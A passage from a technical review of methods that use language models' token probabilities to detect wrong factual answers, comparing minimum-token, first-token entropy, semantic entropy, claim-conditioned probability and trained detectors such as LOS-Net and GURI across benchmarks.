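Santilli and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a wider comparison of seven grading methods, eight detectors, four models and four datasets. The ranking of the detectors changed with the grading method, and the product of the probabilities and perplexity were among the detectors whose ranks changed most. They also had four annotators label each of 450 answers. Language-model graders agreed best with the annotators, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that requires the response to contain the whole reference answer but ignores the response's length. This version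 resembles the string search that Orgad and colleagues used and has the same weakness, which is that a response listing several candidate answers can pass. Results also depend on the ROUGE-L score at which an answer counts as correct. Earlier studies had used cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0 for the ordinary version, and the best value varied between datasets.

They recommend language-model graders but warn against using the same model for both grading and detection, because its mistakes could then affect both the labels and the scores.

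### How much of LSC's advantage is length?

Qiao and colleagues measured how strongly each score rises with response length among answers graded correct. The table lists these correlations beside the average AUROCs on the four question-answering datasets. For every score, a higher value means a more suspect answer.

| Score | Correlation with length | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | −0.08 | 0.62 |
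| Minimum token | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Lowest pair of tokens | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Lowest pair of words (LSC) | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Lowest single word | 0.43 | 0.81 |

Apart from one small reversal, the scores that rise most with length also have the highest AUROCs. Grading that marks long answers wrong would produce this pattern, but it could also arise if long answers are actually wrong more often. The dependence on length causes many false alarms. At a cut-off that catches 80% of wrong answers, LSC flags 30% of the correct answers in the shortest quarter of responses and 71% in the longest quarter.

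Two further results suggest that length accounts for much of LSC's advantage. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Qiao and colleagues had a language model grade the answers. LSC scored 0.518, close to guessing, while the minimum scored 0.615. This test used only one answering model. On RAGTruth, they paired false and accurate responses of similar word count from the same model and task. LSC gave the false response the higher score in only 52% of pairs.

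The problem also affects the disagreement between Orgad and colleagues and Luo and colleagues. The AUROC of 0.888 for the minimum on TriviaQA comes from these experiments, which used an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B and graded answers by embedding similarity. Orgad and colleagues measured only 0.59 for the whole-response minimum, also with an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. The prompts and model versions may differ, but 0.888 is weaker support for the higher results from 2024 than it first appeared.

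### Quantiles and a commercial model

The minimum is a quantile, the value a chosen fraction of the way through an answer's token probabilities when they are sorted from lowest to highest. Quantile 0 is the minimum, 0.5 the median, and 1 the maximum. Gupta and colleagues tested quantiles as a way to reduce the dependence on length, using FLAN-T5 models. For each score, they plotted the two-model system's accuracy against the share of questions the small model passed to the other model, and measured the area under the curve. The table shows how far this area was above or below the area for passing on questions at random.

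| Score | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Product | −13.1% | +2.2% |
| Geometric mean | +3.6% | +1.7% |
| Quantile 0 (minimum) | −13.1% | +2.2% |
| Quantile 0.4 | +4.8% | −0.5% |
| Quantile 0.8 | +2.4% | −0.7% |

No quantile worked best on every dataset. The minimum did worse than random choice on TriviaQA, but it could still have detected wrong answers. Passing a question to the larger model helps only if that model can answer it, and the two models averaged only about 8% accuracy on TriviaQA. The questions with the lowest minimum may have been too hard for either model.

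Most of these experiments used open models, but Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, compared the minimum token probability with the length-normalised probability on Google's commercial Gemini 1.0 Pro. They also tested other detectors on GPT-3.5, but couldn't compute these two scores because the version they used did not return token probabilities. They asked 1,000 questions from each of six datasets and chose a cut-off for each score to maximise F1, which combines precision and recall in identifying correct answers.

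The minimum did better than the length-normalised probability on both sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and PopQA, and on two multiple-choice sets, but worse on both sets of arithmetic problems. On Natural Questions, the minimum reached an F1 of 0.56, close to the 0.57 of the best method that compared the answer with 15 further responses. On PopQA, it reached 0.46, compared with 0.53 for that kind of method. For this model, the minimum was a reasonable choice for factual questions when generating extra responses took too much compute.

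### Training a classifier on the probabilities

A classifier can learn from labeled answers how to combine several scores. Gupta and colleagues trained a small network on the quantiles, the product and the geometric mean, and found that training helped most where the usual scores worked badly. On TriviaQA, the network improved on random choice by 15%, compared with 5% for the best fixed score. On SQuAD, it gained 2.0%, slightly less than the 2.2% gained by using the minimum.

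Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation*, used just four features, which they took from a second model that read the finished answer:

- the minimum token probability;
- the mean token probability;
- the largest gap between the probability of the second model's preferred token and that of the token in the answer;
- the smallest gap between the probabilities of the most and least likely tokens in the vocabulary.

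HaluEval pairs each question with a correct answer and a hallucinated one, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The classifiers reached 95% accuracy on this benchmark when the second model was BART, which is tuned to summarize news, but only 73% when it was the much larger Llama-2-7B.

The 95% is unlikely to reflect knowledge of the facts. When Quevedo and colleagues removed the question and gave BART only the answer, accuracy was 96%. Nobody can tell whether an answer is correct without knowing the question, so the classifier must have relied largely on how the two kinds of answer were written. It may have used length, since *The Illusion of Progress* found that the hallucinated texts in HaluEval tend to be longer. Such differences in writing may also explain why a second model's probabilities worked here but barely beat guessing when Manakul and colleagues tried them on GPT-3 passages, where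 GPT-3 had written both the true and the false sentences.

*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) keeps the probabilities in order instead of reducing them to a few numbers. At each position, the detector's input is the log-probabilities of 20 tokens, including the chosen one, and five features computed from them, such as how widely the probability spreads over the alternatives. A network with 5 million parameters processes the sequence in both directions. Shapiro and colleagues trained it on about 60,000 labeled responses and tested it on tasks ranging from summaries and questions to mathematics and code.

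With log-probabilities from Llama-3.1-8B, the network reached an F1 of 0.670, averaged over the true and false classes. The best classifier given only summary statistics of each response reached 0.430. When given just one log-probability per position, the network reached 0.593, so most of the gain came from keeping the sequence and the rest from including the alternatives. Length doesn't explain the result, because it predicted the labels with an AUROC of only 0.56, against 0.72 for the network.

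Those gains come mostly from long responses, where uncertainty can rise and fall many times. An answer of two or three tokens has hardly any sequence to learn from. Shapiro and colleagues also didn't compare their network with the minimum over exact answer tokens. Using their network to check short factual answers would require thousands of labeled responses and a separately trained detector for each language model, while the minimum requires neither.

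## Reading only the first token of the answer

*The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) used only the probabilities at the first token of a short answer, whereas Shapiro and colleagues kept those at every position. The resulting score did about as well as having the model write ten more answers and counting how many agreed with the original.

### Why so much depends on the first token

Once a model has written the start of a name, it computes every later probability as if that start were right, as in the earlier "Charleston" example. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) gives an extreme example, measuring the probabilities Llama-3-8B gave to "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone" as the answer to a request to explain Obama. The tokens of "Harry Potter" had probabilities near zero, but the tokens from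 "Philosopher" onward had probabilities near one.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested the effect of the first token by changing it. They gave 16 instruction-tuned models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. Some of these corrections may be guesses from the hint, since a model told that an Olympic host city starts with "P" can guess Paris. But wrong first tokens changed answers too. In one test, on questions where the correct first token was not among Llama-3.1-8B's likely candidates, a wrong first token changed the model's answer 78% of the time, mostly to another of the right type, such as a different city.

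The effect can extend beyond the name to the explanation that follows. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with false claims. When asked separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%.

### Entropy instead of the written token's probability

Gabriel and Wang find the first answer token by skipping spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". They take the 100 largest probabilities at that position and divide them by their sum, so that they add up to 1. With $\tilde p_1, \dots, \tilde p_{100}$ for the results, the score is

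$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{100} \tilde p_i \ln \tilde p_i, \qquad \phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 when one token has all the probability and $\ln 100$ when all 100 tokens have equal shares, so the score runs from 1 (certain) to 0 (evenly spread). An even split between ten tokens gives 0.5. Dividing by $\ln 100$ rescales the score without changing its AUROC.

The probability of the written token ignores how the remaining probability is divided, while entropy depends on it. Three invented distributions show the difference:

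| Probabilities at the first answer token | Written token | $\phi_{\text{first}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 0.50, and fifty others at 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.60, and forty others at 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The first two rows have the same token probability but very different entropy scores, and the two scores rank the first and third rows in opposite orders. If the probabilities were perfectly calibrated and each token stood for one answer, the third answer would be the most likely to be correct, and token probability would correctly rank it first. Entropy would do better if a wide spread showed that the model lacked the fact and that even a probability of 0.60 was too high. Gabriel and Wang didn't test the written token's probability, so their results don't show which effect is stronger.

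The formula also needs more data than the other token scores. It uses 100 probabilities, while the commercial services described earlier returned 20 per position. A version with 20 would be easy to compute, but Gabriel and Wang tried only 100.

### Results against ten sampled answers

The experiment used three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA. The models answered from memory, with greedy decoding and an instruction to use as few words as possible. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, judged each answer against the accepted ones. Unlike ROUGE-L, this method doesn't penalize answers for their length, but the judge may favor answers from the smaller Qwen model.

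For comparison, Gabriel and Wang sampled ten more answers to each question and measured how many agreed with the greedy answer, either in exact wording or in meaning. To compare meanings, they used a separate model that tests whether two answers imply each other. They also prompted each model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Dataset | Model | Correct answers | First token | Same meaning | Same wording | Stated confidence |
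|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.866 | 0.632 |
| | Mistral-7B | 25% | 0.842 | 0.775 | 0.778 | 0.701 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.769 | 0.614 |
| | Mistral-7B | 62% | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.718 | 0.696 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.758 | 0.774 |
| Mean | | 42% | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.791 | 0.700 |

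To check whether the first-token score's lead over agreement in meaning was due to chance, Gabriel and Wang repeatedly resampled the 1,000 questions with replacement and counted how often the lead disappeared. The lead was significant in three of the six cases (Mistral and Qwen on PopQA, and Qwen on TriviaQA). They therefore describe the first-token score as matching agreement in meaning, not as generally better.

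The first-token score needs one generated answer and the sampling methods need eleven, so it takes about one eleventh of the compute for generation. Measuring agreement in meaning also requires comparing the answers. The minimum and mean token probabilities take as little compute as the first-token score, so compute is a reason to prefer token scores to sampling, but not a reason to prefer the first token to the rest of the answer.

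Luo and colleagues reported a score of only 0.61 on PopQA for minimum token probability with the base model Llama-3-8B. The entropy score, which also uses softmax probabilities, reached at least 0.84 on PopQA with all three models. The models, prompts and formulas differ, but softmax probabilities can separate right from wrong answers on this dataset.

### What sampling adds

Ten samples measure uncertainty coarsely, because agreement can take only eleven values and many questions tie. Gabriel and Wang's sampling settings make this worse. Suppose the two candidates for the first token have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. A temperature of 0.7 raises the larger to about 0.96. If the top-p filter of 0.95 is applied after the temperature, as is usual, it then removes the less likely token, and all ten samples begin the same way. The same happens when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. The first-token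 score still separates the two cases, at 0.93 for the first and 0.99 for the second.

Part of the first token's advantage may therefore come from finer measurement. The results show that the first token does at least as well as ten samples drawn in this way, but not that it holds more information than the full distribution of answers.

Gabriel and Wang also found that the first-token score correlated with agreement in meaning, with coefficients from 0.54 to 0.76 (mean 0.67). Combining the two signals in a logistic regression raised the AUROC by an average of 0.021 over the first-token score alone. They call this gain small, but it is nearly as large as the first-token score's average lead of 0.027 over agreement in meaning. The gain was largest, at 0.045, for Mistral on TriviaQA, where both signals were weakest.

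Answer length explains little of the result. Longer answers had slightly lower first-token scores, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.25. Wrong answers tend to be longer, so Gabriel and Wang measured the correlation again after controlling for correctness. It almost vanished on PopQA (−0.02 to −0.04). On TriviaQA, it stayed at −0.18 for Llama and −0.17 for Mistral, so the score still depends somewhat on length there.

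### Is the first token better than the minimum?

Gabriel and Wang didn't test the mean, maximum or minimum token probability, so their study can't show that the first token beats any of them. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, came closer to that comparison, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used the first token's probability instead of its entropy, and didn't skip any tokens at the start of the response. The table gives AUROCs for trivia, reading-comprehension questions in several languages (MLQA), and arithmetic word problems (SVAMP).

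| Score | TriviaQA | MLQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 0.806 | 0.580 | 0.721 |
| Minimum | 0.795 | 0.741 | 0.745 |
| Mean | 0.774 | 0.692 | 0.782 |
| Product | 0.811 | 0.812 | 0.791 |
| Highest entropy at any token | 0.820 | 0.745 | 0.763 |

On TriviaQA, the first token's probability is a slightly better signal than the minimum and a slightly worse one than the product. On the other two datasets, it is the worst of the five. An arithmetic error can occur at any digit, so the first token of a worked solution is unlikely to reveal it.

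Xu and colleagues also tested seven other models on TriviaQA. Among the existing scores they compared with their own method, first-token probability had the highest AUROC for three models, the product of the token probabilities for two, and maximum token entropy for two. On trivia questions, the first token can contain nearly all the useful information, but whether its probability outperforms the better whole-answer scores depends on the model.

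Sok and colleagues found much the same when they compared token positions within an answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, first-token entropy separated right from wrong answers nearly as well as average entropy over the whole answer, and much better than entropy at the second or third token. Across their 16 models and three English datasets, the AUROC of first-token entropy ranged from about 0.6 to 0.85.

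### False passages in longer text

Snel and Oh found the same difference in text written from supplied documents, with an AUROC close to 0.8 for the first token of an unsupported passage and barely above 0.5 for later tokens. They studied Mistral-7B-Instruct and three sizes of Llama-2-chat, with roughly 1,400 to 2,000 unsupported passages per model. Entropy distinguished the first token most clearly of the signals they tried.

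The figure of 0.8 may overstate how well entropy detects falsehood. Snel and Oh compared the first tokens of false passages with supported tokens of every kind, including word endings and other tokens that are easy to predict from the preceding text. The first token of a true name can also have high entropy, because many names could come next. A stricter test would compare the first tokens of false claims with the first tokens of true ones. Gabriel and Wang do this for short answers by scoring every answer, right or wrong, at its first token.

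An early signal is useful for monitoring text as a model writes it. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) treats the start of a false passage as a change to detect as soon as possible, because if the alarm comes ten tokens later, the reader has already seen the claim.

### When the response starts with something else

The method depends on the answer coming first. In a full sentence, the first token may be "The" or part of the question's subject, whose probability doesn't indicate whether the model knows the answer. Gabriel and Wang's rule doesn't skip such words, so it relies on the instruction to answer briefly.

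Seo and colleagues measured how often this happens when Llama-3-8B-Instruct is asked to explain something. With an ordinary prompt, the most likely first token repeated part of the subject's name in 84.5% of cases. With an instruction to answer in one word, this fell to 12.1%. (These figures follow the paper's text; its table has the two columns the other way round.)

They then predicted errors with a score based on the largest probabilities at the first token. The one-word instruction raised the score's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.72 on Mintaka, a set of factual questions, and from 0.75 to 0.78 on HotpotQA, but lowered it from 0.71 to 0.69 on ParaRel, another factual set. Asking for a brief answer usually helps, though the first token can still be uninformative.

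### Two candidates called John

Even when the answer comes first, its first token may not identify it. Suppose we ask a model who the first Chief Justice of the United States was. The correct answer is John Jay, but John Marshall, the fourth, is more famous. The model gives "John" a probability of 0.97 and "Oliver" 0.03. After "John", it gives "Marshall" 0.55, "Jay" 0.43 and "Rutledge" 0.02, so it writes "John Marshall".

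The same model correctly names Roger Taney as the Chief Justice who swore in Abraham Lincoln in 1861. It assigns a probability of 0.85 to "Roger" and 0.15 to "Salmon", the first name of Taney's successor. All these numbers are invented.

| Answer | Truth | Token probabilities | $\phi_{\text{first}}$ | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Marshall | wrong | 0.97, 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
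| Roger Taney | correct | 0.85, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

The first-token score ranks the wrong answer higher because the model gave "John" a probability near 1 and a lower probability only to the surname. The minimum and the mean both rank the answers correctly. If the model had answered with surnames alone, the lower probability would have appeared at the first token.

This case violates an assumption that Huang and colleagues use in a proof about named entities. They assume that the first token determines the name and that all later tokens have probabilities close to 1. The length-normalised probability of a name with $m$ tokens would then be about $p_1^{1/m}$, where $p_1$ is the probability of the first token. For "John Marshall", this approximation gives 0.98, but the actual value is 0.73.

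How often answers share a first token depends on the question, and the universities and mothers' names described earlier are extreme cases. When asked where people studied, the model in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* gave "University" as its most likely first token for 54 of 91 people, but more than 25% of the distinct answers shared a first token with another answer in only 6 of the 47 kinds of fact. These figures don't measure how often a model hesitates between two names that start with the same token, so they don't give the rate of errors like "John Marshall".

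Classification tasks can avoid the problem by using labels with different first tokens. In *How Confident Is the First Token?*, Chen, Ju and Qi (2026) propose using first-token uncertainty to gauge a model's understanding in such tasks, and note that answers to questions may span several tokens. When the answer is a name, taking the highest entropy over all its tokens would cover both the first name and the surname, as the minimum token probability does.

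## Correct answers that receive low probability

A model can favor one answer and still give that answer's tokens low probabilities, because it divides the probability among the different ways of writing the answer. "New York City", "NYC" and "the city of New York" name the same place. If a model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, the place has a total probability of 1, but no single wording has more than 0.50. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this problem in multiple-choice tests. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "Canada" a lower probability than "USA" but a higher one than "U.S. of A.".

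### Two identical lists of probabilities

Suppose we ask a model which US city hosted the 1964 World's Fair, and then which city hosted the 1904 one. It answers "New York City" both times. That is right for 1964 but wrong for 1904, when the fair was in St. Louis. The table shows the answers the model could have given, with invented probabilities for each answer's first token.

| Probability | 1964 | 1904 |
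|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | New York City (written) | New York City (written) |
| 0.30 | NYC | Chicago |
| 0.20 | The city of New York | St. Louis |

In both cases, "York" and "City" get 0.99 and 0.98. Both answers therefore have a minimum of 0.50, a mean of 0.82 and a maximum of 0.99. The entropy at the first token is also the same. This pair counts as a tie in an AUROC calculation, and no formula for combining these probabilities could separate the two answers. We can tell them apart only by adding up the probabilities by city, which gives New York 1.00 in the first case and 0.50 in the second.

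Scoring only the exact answer tokens doesn't help here, because these wordings compete within the answer itself.

### Wordings, spellings and several right answers

In the 1964 example, the score is low because the probability is split among alternative wordings. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss as the total probability of all the wordings minus the probability of the one being scored, which is 0.50 here. In a multiple-choice test, this loss can't change which option wins if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. In hallucination detection, though, any probability that goes to another wording lowers the score of the one the model wrote.

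Variant spellings and unusual word splits can lower an answer's score even when the model strongly favors one person or place. English texts spell the surname of the former Libyan leader as Gaddafi, Qaddafi and Kadafi, so the probability after "Muammar" is divided among these spellings. A rare name that the tokenizer splits into several uncommon pieces, as Huang and colleagues describe, is also more likely to have a low minimum token probability.

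Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:", so that an answer doesn't score lower just because its wording is rare. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on a set of common-sense questions from 61% to 67%. The method needs only one extra probability for each option, but Holtzman and colleagues tested it for choosing between options, not for detecting wrong answers.

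Some questions have several right answers. Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in both physics and chemistry, so a model asked to name a science for which she won the prize might give each a probability of 0.50. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) points out that two answers labeled correct in training have to share a total probability of at most 1. A model that is uncertain between one right and one wrong answer could produce the same probabilities.

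*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that correct answers to questions with several correct answers had higher uncertainty scores than correct answers to questions with only one, and that their scores overlapped more with those of wrong answers. Underspecified questions had the opposite effect, since models often chose one interpretation and gave it a high probability. However, *MAQA* (2024), which introduced a dataset of questions with several answers, found that entropy and agreement between samples still gave useful estimates of gaps in a model's knowledge.

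### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning before measuring how widely the probability spreads. To compute it, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, sample several answers to the same question and compare them with an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another. Two answers belong to the same group if each follows from the other in the context of the question. If $p(c \mid x)$ is the total probability of the answers in group $c$, then

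$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x)$$

In their example, a model must name the capital of France. If it assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "Rome" and 0.1 to "London", the entropy is 0.94 with or without grouping answers by meaning. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", grouping lowers the entropy to 0.33. In the World's Fair example, the semantic entropy is 0 for 1964 and 1.03 for 1904. A model can produce too many different answers to list, so in practice the researchers estimate the entropy from the samples.

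With OPT-30B, a base model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA. When ten sampled answers were grouped with others of the same meaning, they formed 1.9 groups on average when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. The number of groups alone gave an AUROC of 0.79.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested six instruction-tuned models on five datasets with answers about a sentence long. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning. Grouping should help most with answers of this length, because a sentence can be rephrased in many ways. With the very short answers that Gabriel and Wang asked for, first-token entropy did just as well as comparing meanings. Asking for a short answer may remove much of the competition between phrasings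 before any score is calculated.

Semantic entropy needs no labeled answers, but Farquhar and colleagues had to generate ten extra answers per question and compare them with an entailment model. A version that only counts how many answers share each meaning works without token probabilities.

Grouping can cause false alarms of its own. When Llama-2-70B said that a television service launched on "1 October 1998", some samples gave the full date and others only the year. The entailment model put the two forms in different groups, so the method flagged a correct answer. Grouping also can't fix the Curie example, because physics and chemistry are different answers. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that the plain probability of the answer often did better than semantic entropy on datasets of ambiguous questions.

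### Claim-conditioned probability

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, avoid sampling by looking at the alternatives to each word in a single response. They point out that a word can have a low probability for three reasons:

- the model could have made a different kind of claim at that point, such as giving the year someone graduated instead of the subject;
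- it could have used another word for the same thing;
- it could have stated a different fact.

Only the last is a reason to suspect an error. Their score, claim-conditioned probability, removes the other two by substituting each of the ten most probable alternatives into the text and comparing the result with the original, again with an entailment model. For the written word $x_j$,

$$\text{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\text{total probability of alternatives with the same meaning}}{\text{total probability of alternatives that agree or conflict}}$$

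The written word itself counts as having the same meaning. Alternatives that neither support nor contradict the original drop out of the calculation.

Suppose a model writes "He was a physician", and its probabilities after "He was a" are 0.30 for "physician", 0.25 for "doctor", 0.20 for "keen", 0.15 for "lawyer" and 0.10 for "dentist". "Doctor" supports the original claim, "lawyer" and "dentist" conflict with it, and "keen" is excluded because it would begin a different kind of claim. The score is the total probability of "physician" and "doctor" (0.55) divided by the total for all the words except "keen" (0.80). This gives 0.69, more than twice the 0.30 probability of "physician" alone.

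To score a whole claim, Fadeeva and colleagues multiply the scores of its words, leaving out function words such as "the". They tested this on English biographies written by four models, using an automatic fact-checker based on Wikipedia to label the claims. The AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.71, compared with 0.54 to 0.64 for the product of the ordinary probabilities. On 100 claims checked by people, the AUROC was 0.78 for their score and 0.67 for the ordinary product. In a biography of Madonna, their score correctly flagged the number of Grammy Awards, while the ordinary product flagged a true claim.

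The entailment model added 8% to the running time, or 3% when the researchers used a smaller one that worked about as well. These figures exclude the time GPT-4 took to split each biography into separate claims. The method needs labeled answers only to choose a cut-off, but it needs several alternatives at each position. Using five instead of ten lowered the AUROC by 0.02.

### HalluEntity: too many flags

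Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) tested in *HalluEntity* how well such scores identify false details in longer texts. They divided 157 ChatGPT-written biographies into 18,785 entities, short units such as a date or a place name, of which about 15% were false. They computed token uncertainty scores with 17 other models and averaged them within each entity.

The first version of the paper, *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, gives these results for Llama-3-8B. "Likelihood" is the negative log-probability of the generated token. Precision and recall are for the cut-off with the highest F1.

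| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

More than 80% of the entities flagged by likelihood or entropy were correct. Claim-conditioned probability, which is designed to reduce false alarms, flagged nearly everything. The choice of score mattered more than the model, and larger models were rarely much better.

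The way the researchers chose the cut-off explains some of the excess. When 15% of the entities are false, flagging all of them gives an F1 of 0.26, so the cut-off with the highest F1 for a weak score can be one that flags nearly everything. But the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, is 0.57, still close to guessing.

A more serious problem is that none of the 17 models wrote the biographies, and Manakul and colleagues had already found that scores from a different model were barely better than guessing. HalluEntity therefore shows how these scores perform when a substitute model checks the text, but it probably overstates how often a model's scores would wrongly flag correct statements in its own writing.

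Likelihood also raised more false alarms near the start of a sentence, where the sentence can still continue in many ways. Of the last six words, 36% were false, compared with 9% of the first six. Focus, the best method, scores only names and other keywords, adjusts for how common each word is, and carries uncertainty forward from earlier words. It requires access to the model's attention weights, and 62% of its flags were still wrong.

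### LOS-Net and GURI

*Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) introduces LOS-Net, a detector network with about 1 million parameters, trained on responses labeled right or wrong. At each position, the network receives a sorted list of the largest probabilities and the probability and rank of the token the model wrote. The paper proves that LOS-Net can approximate the mean, minimum and maximum scores.

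LOS-Net, using the whole response, scored between 0.72 and 0.77 on HotpotQA and Movies for two instruction-tuned models, better than every simple score over the same tokens. However, Orgad and colleagues got at least 0.73 with the same models and datasets by taking the minimum over the exact answer tokens, which requires no training.

Sorting the probabilities also discards the words they belong to, as Bar-Shalom and colleagues acknowledge. LOS-Net would therefore get the same input at the first token of both World's Fair answers. Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026) try to fix this in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* with GURI, a detector that keeps the words. They compare a model choosing between "big" and "small" with one choosing between "big" and "huge".

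GURI takes the ten most probable tokens at each position and combines each token's probability with a list of 3,072 numbers that identifies its text. These numbers are random but fixed, so the same text gets the same list whichever model produced it. A small network reduces each combination to one number. A second network, with the same design as LOS-Net, then processes the whole response and estimates the chance that the response is correct. For each model and dataset, Goldshtein and colleagues trained the networks on about 8,000 responses, which they labeled by searching each one for the reference answer.

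The table compares AUROCs for three instruction-tuned models. "Confidence" is the best of the mean, minimum and maximum of the probabilities or their logarithms, chosen using validation data separately for each row. For Natural Questions, the models also received a supporting text.

| Dataset | Model | Confidence | LOS-Net | GURI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Ministral-3-8B | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
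| | Gemma-4-12B | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Natural Questions | Ministral-3-8B | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| | Gemma-4-12B | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | Ministral-3-8B | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| | Gemma-4-12B | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

In all nine cases, GURI scores 0.12 to 0.27 higher than Confidence and 0.02 to 0.12 higher than LOS-Net. On GPT-4.1, which returns only a few candidates per position, it raises the average from 0.67 to 0.72, with no gain on TriviaQA.

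The margin over Confidence is weak evidence about the exact-token minimum. Goldshtein and colleagues made the three open models write exactly 100 tokens for every question, even after they had finished answering, and computed the scores over all 100 tokens. The extra text makes both the mean and the minimum weaker signals. LOS-Net had to process the same text, so its comparison with GURI is fairer.

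It is less clear that GURI improves on LOS-Net by recognizing paraphrases. Random numbers don't reflect the similarity between "big" and "huge", so the network would have to learn it from the labeled responses. When the researchers instead used numbers from a trained language model, which do reflect similar meanings, GURI did slightly worse in all nine cases. GURI may have learned other useful cues, such as words common in refusals, which the labeling rule usually counts as wrong. However, GURI worked just as well when it had the identities of only the alternatives, not the written tokens, which supports the idea behind the method. A direct test would compare its scores on matched cases like the two World's Fair answers.

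GURI needs thousands of labels, but no extra answers or entailment model. A detector trained on one model's responses often worked on another model's responses to the same dataset, where it beat Confidence in 17 of 18 cases. With the same model, training on HotpotQA and testing on TriviaQA, or the reverse, lowered the detector's average AUROC to 0.73. Transfer between either of these datasets and Natural Questions lowered it to 0.53, below the 0.59 that Confidence reached without training.

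## Wrong answers that receive high probability

The tokens of a wrong answer can have probabilities as high as those of a correct one, in which case no score based on those probabilities will flag the error. This can happen when the model has learned a falsehood or a misleading association. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model may therefore complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", although the right answer is Honolulu.

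A model can also give a wrong answer with high probability to a question it answers correctly in another context. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) asked Mistral-7B-Instruct who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*. The model correctly named Scholastic, but when a few sentences in a child's voice came before the question, it named the author, J.K. Rowling, with a probability of 0.99.

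### Errors on facts the model knows

Simhi and colleagues searched for such errors in closed-book answers to TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and followed three steps:

1. Establish that the model knows the answer. After three solved examples, the model answers the question once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The question stays in the test only if the model is consistently correct.
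2. Change the prompt. A short introduction and one solved example now come before the question, and the model answers with greedy decoding.
3. Keep the wrong answers whose certainty is above a threshold.

In the "child" setting, the introduction comes from someone who asks for help with the hard parts of a big school project. The "Alice-Bob" setting describes two students taking a difficult test that they only need to pass. Alice, the smarter one, asks the questions and Bob answers them. The Alice-Bob introduction contains deliberate misspellings, such as "acheive" and "guss". Neither introduction gives any information about the answer.

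Simhi and colleagues measured certainty mainly by the probability of the first answer token, after skipping words such as "The" and "answer". They also tried the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy.

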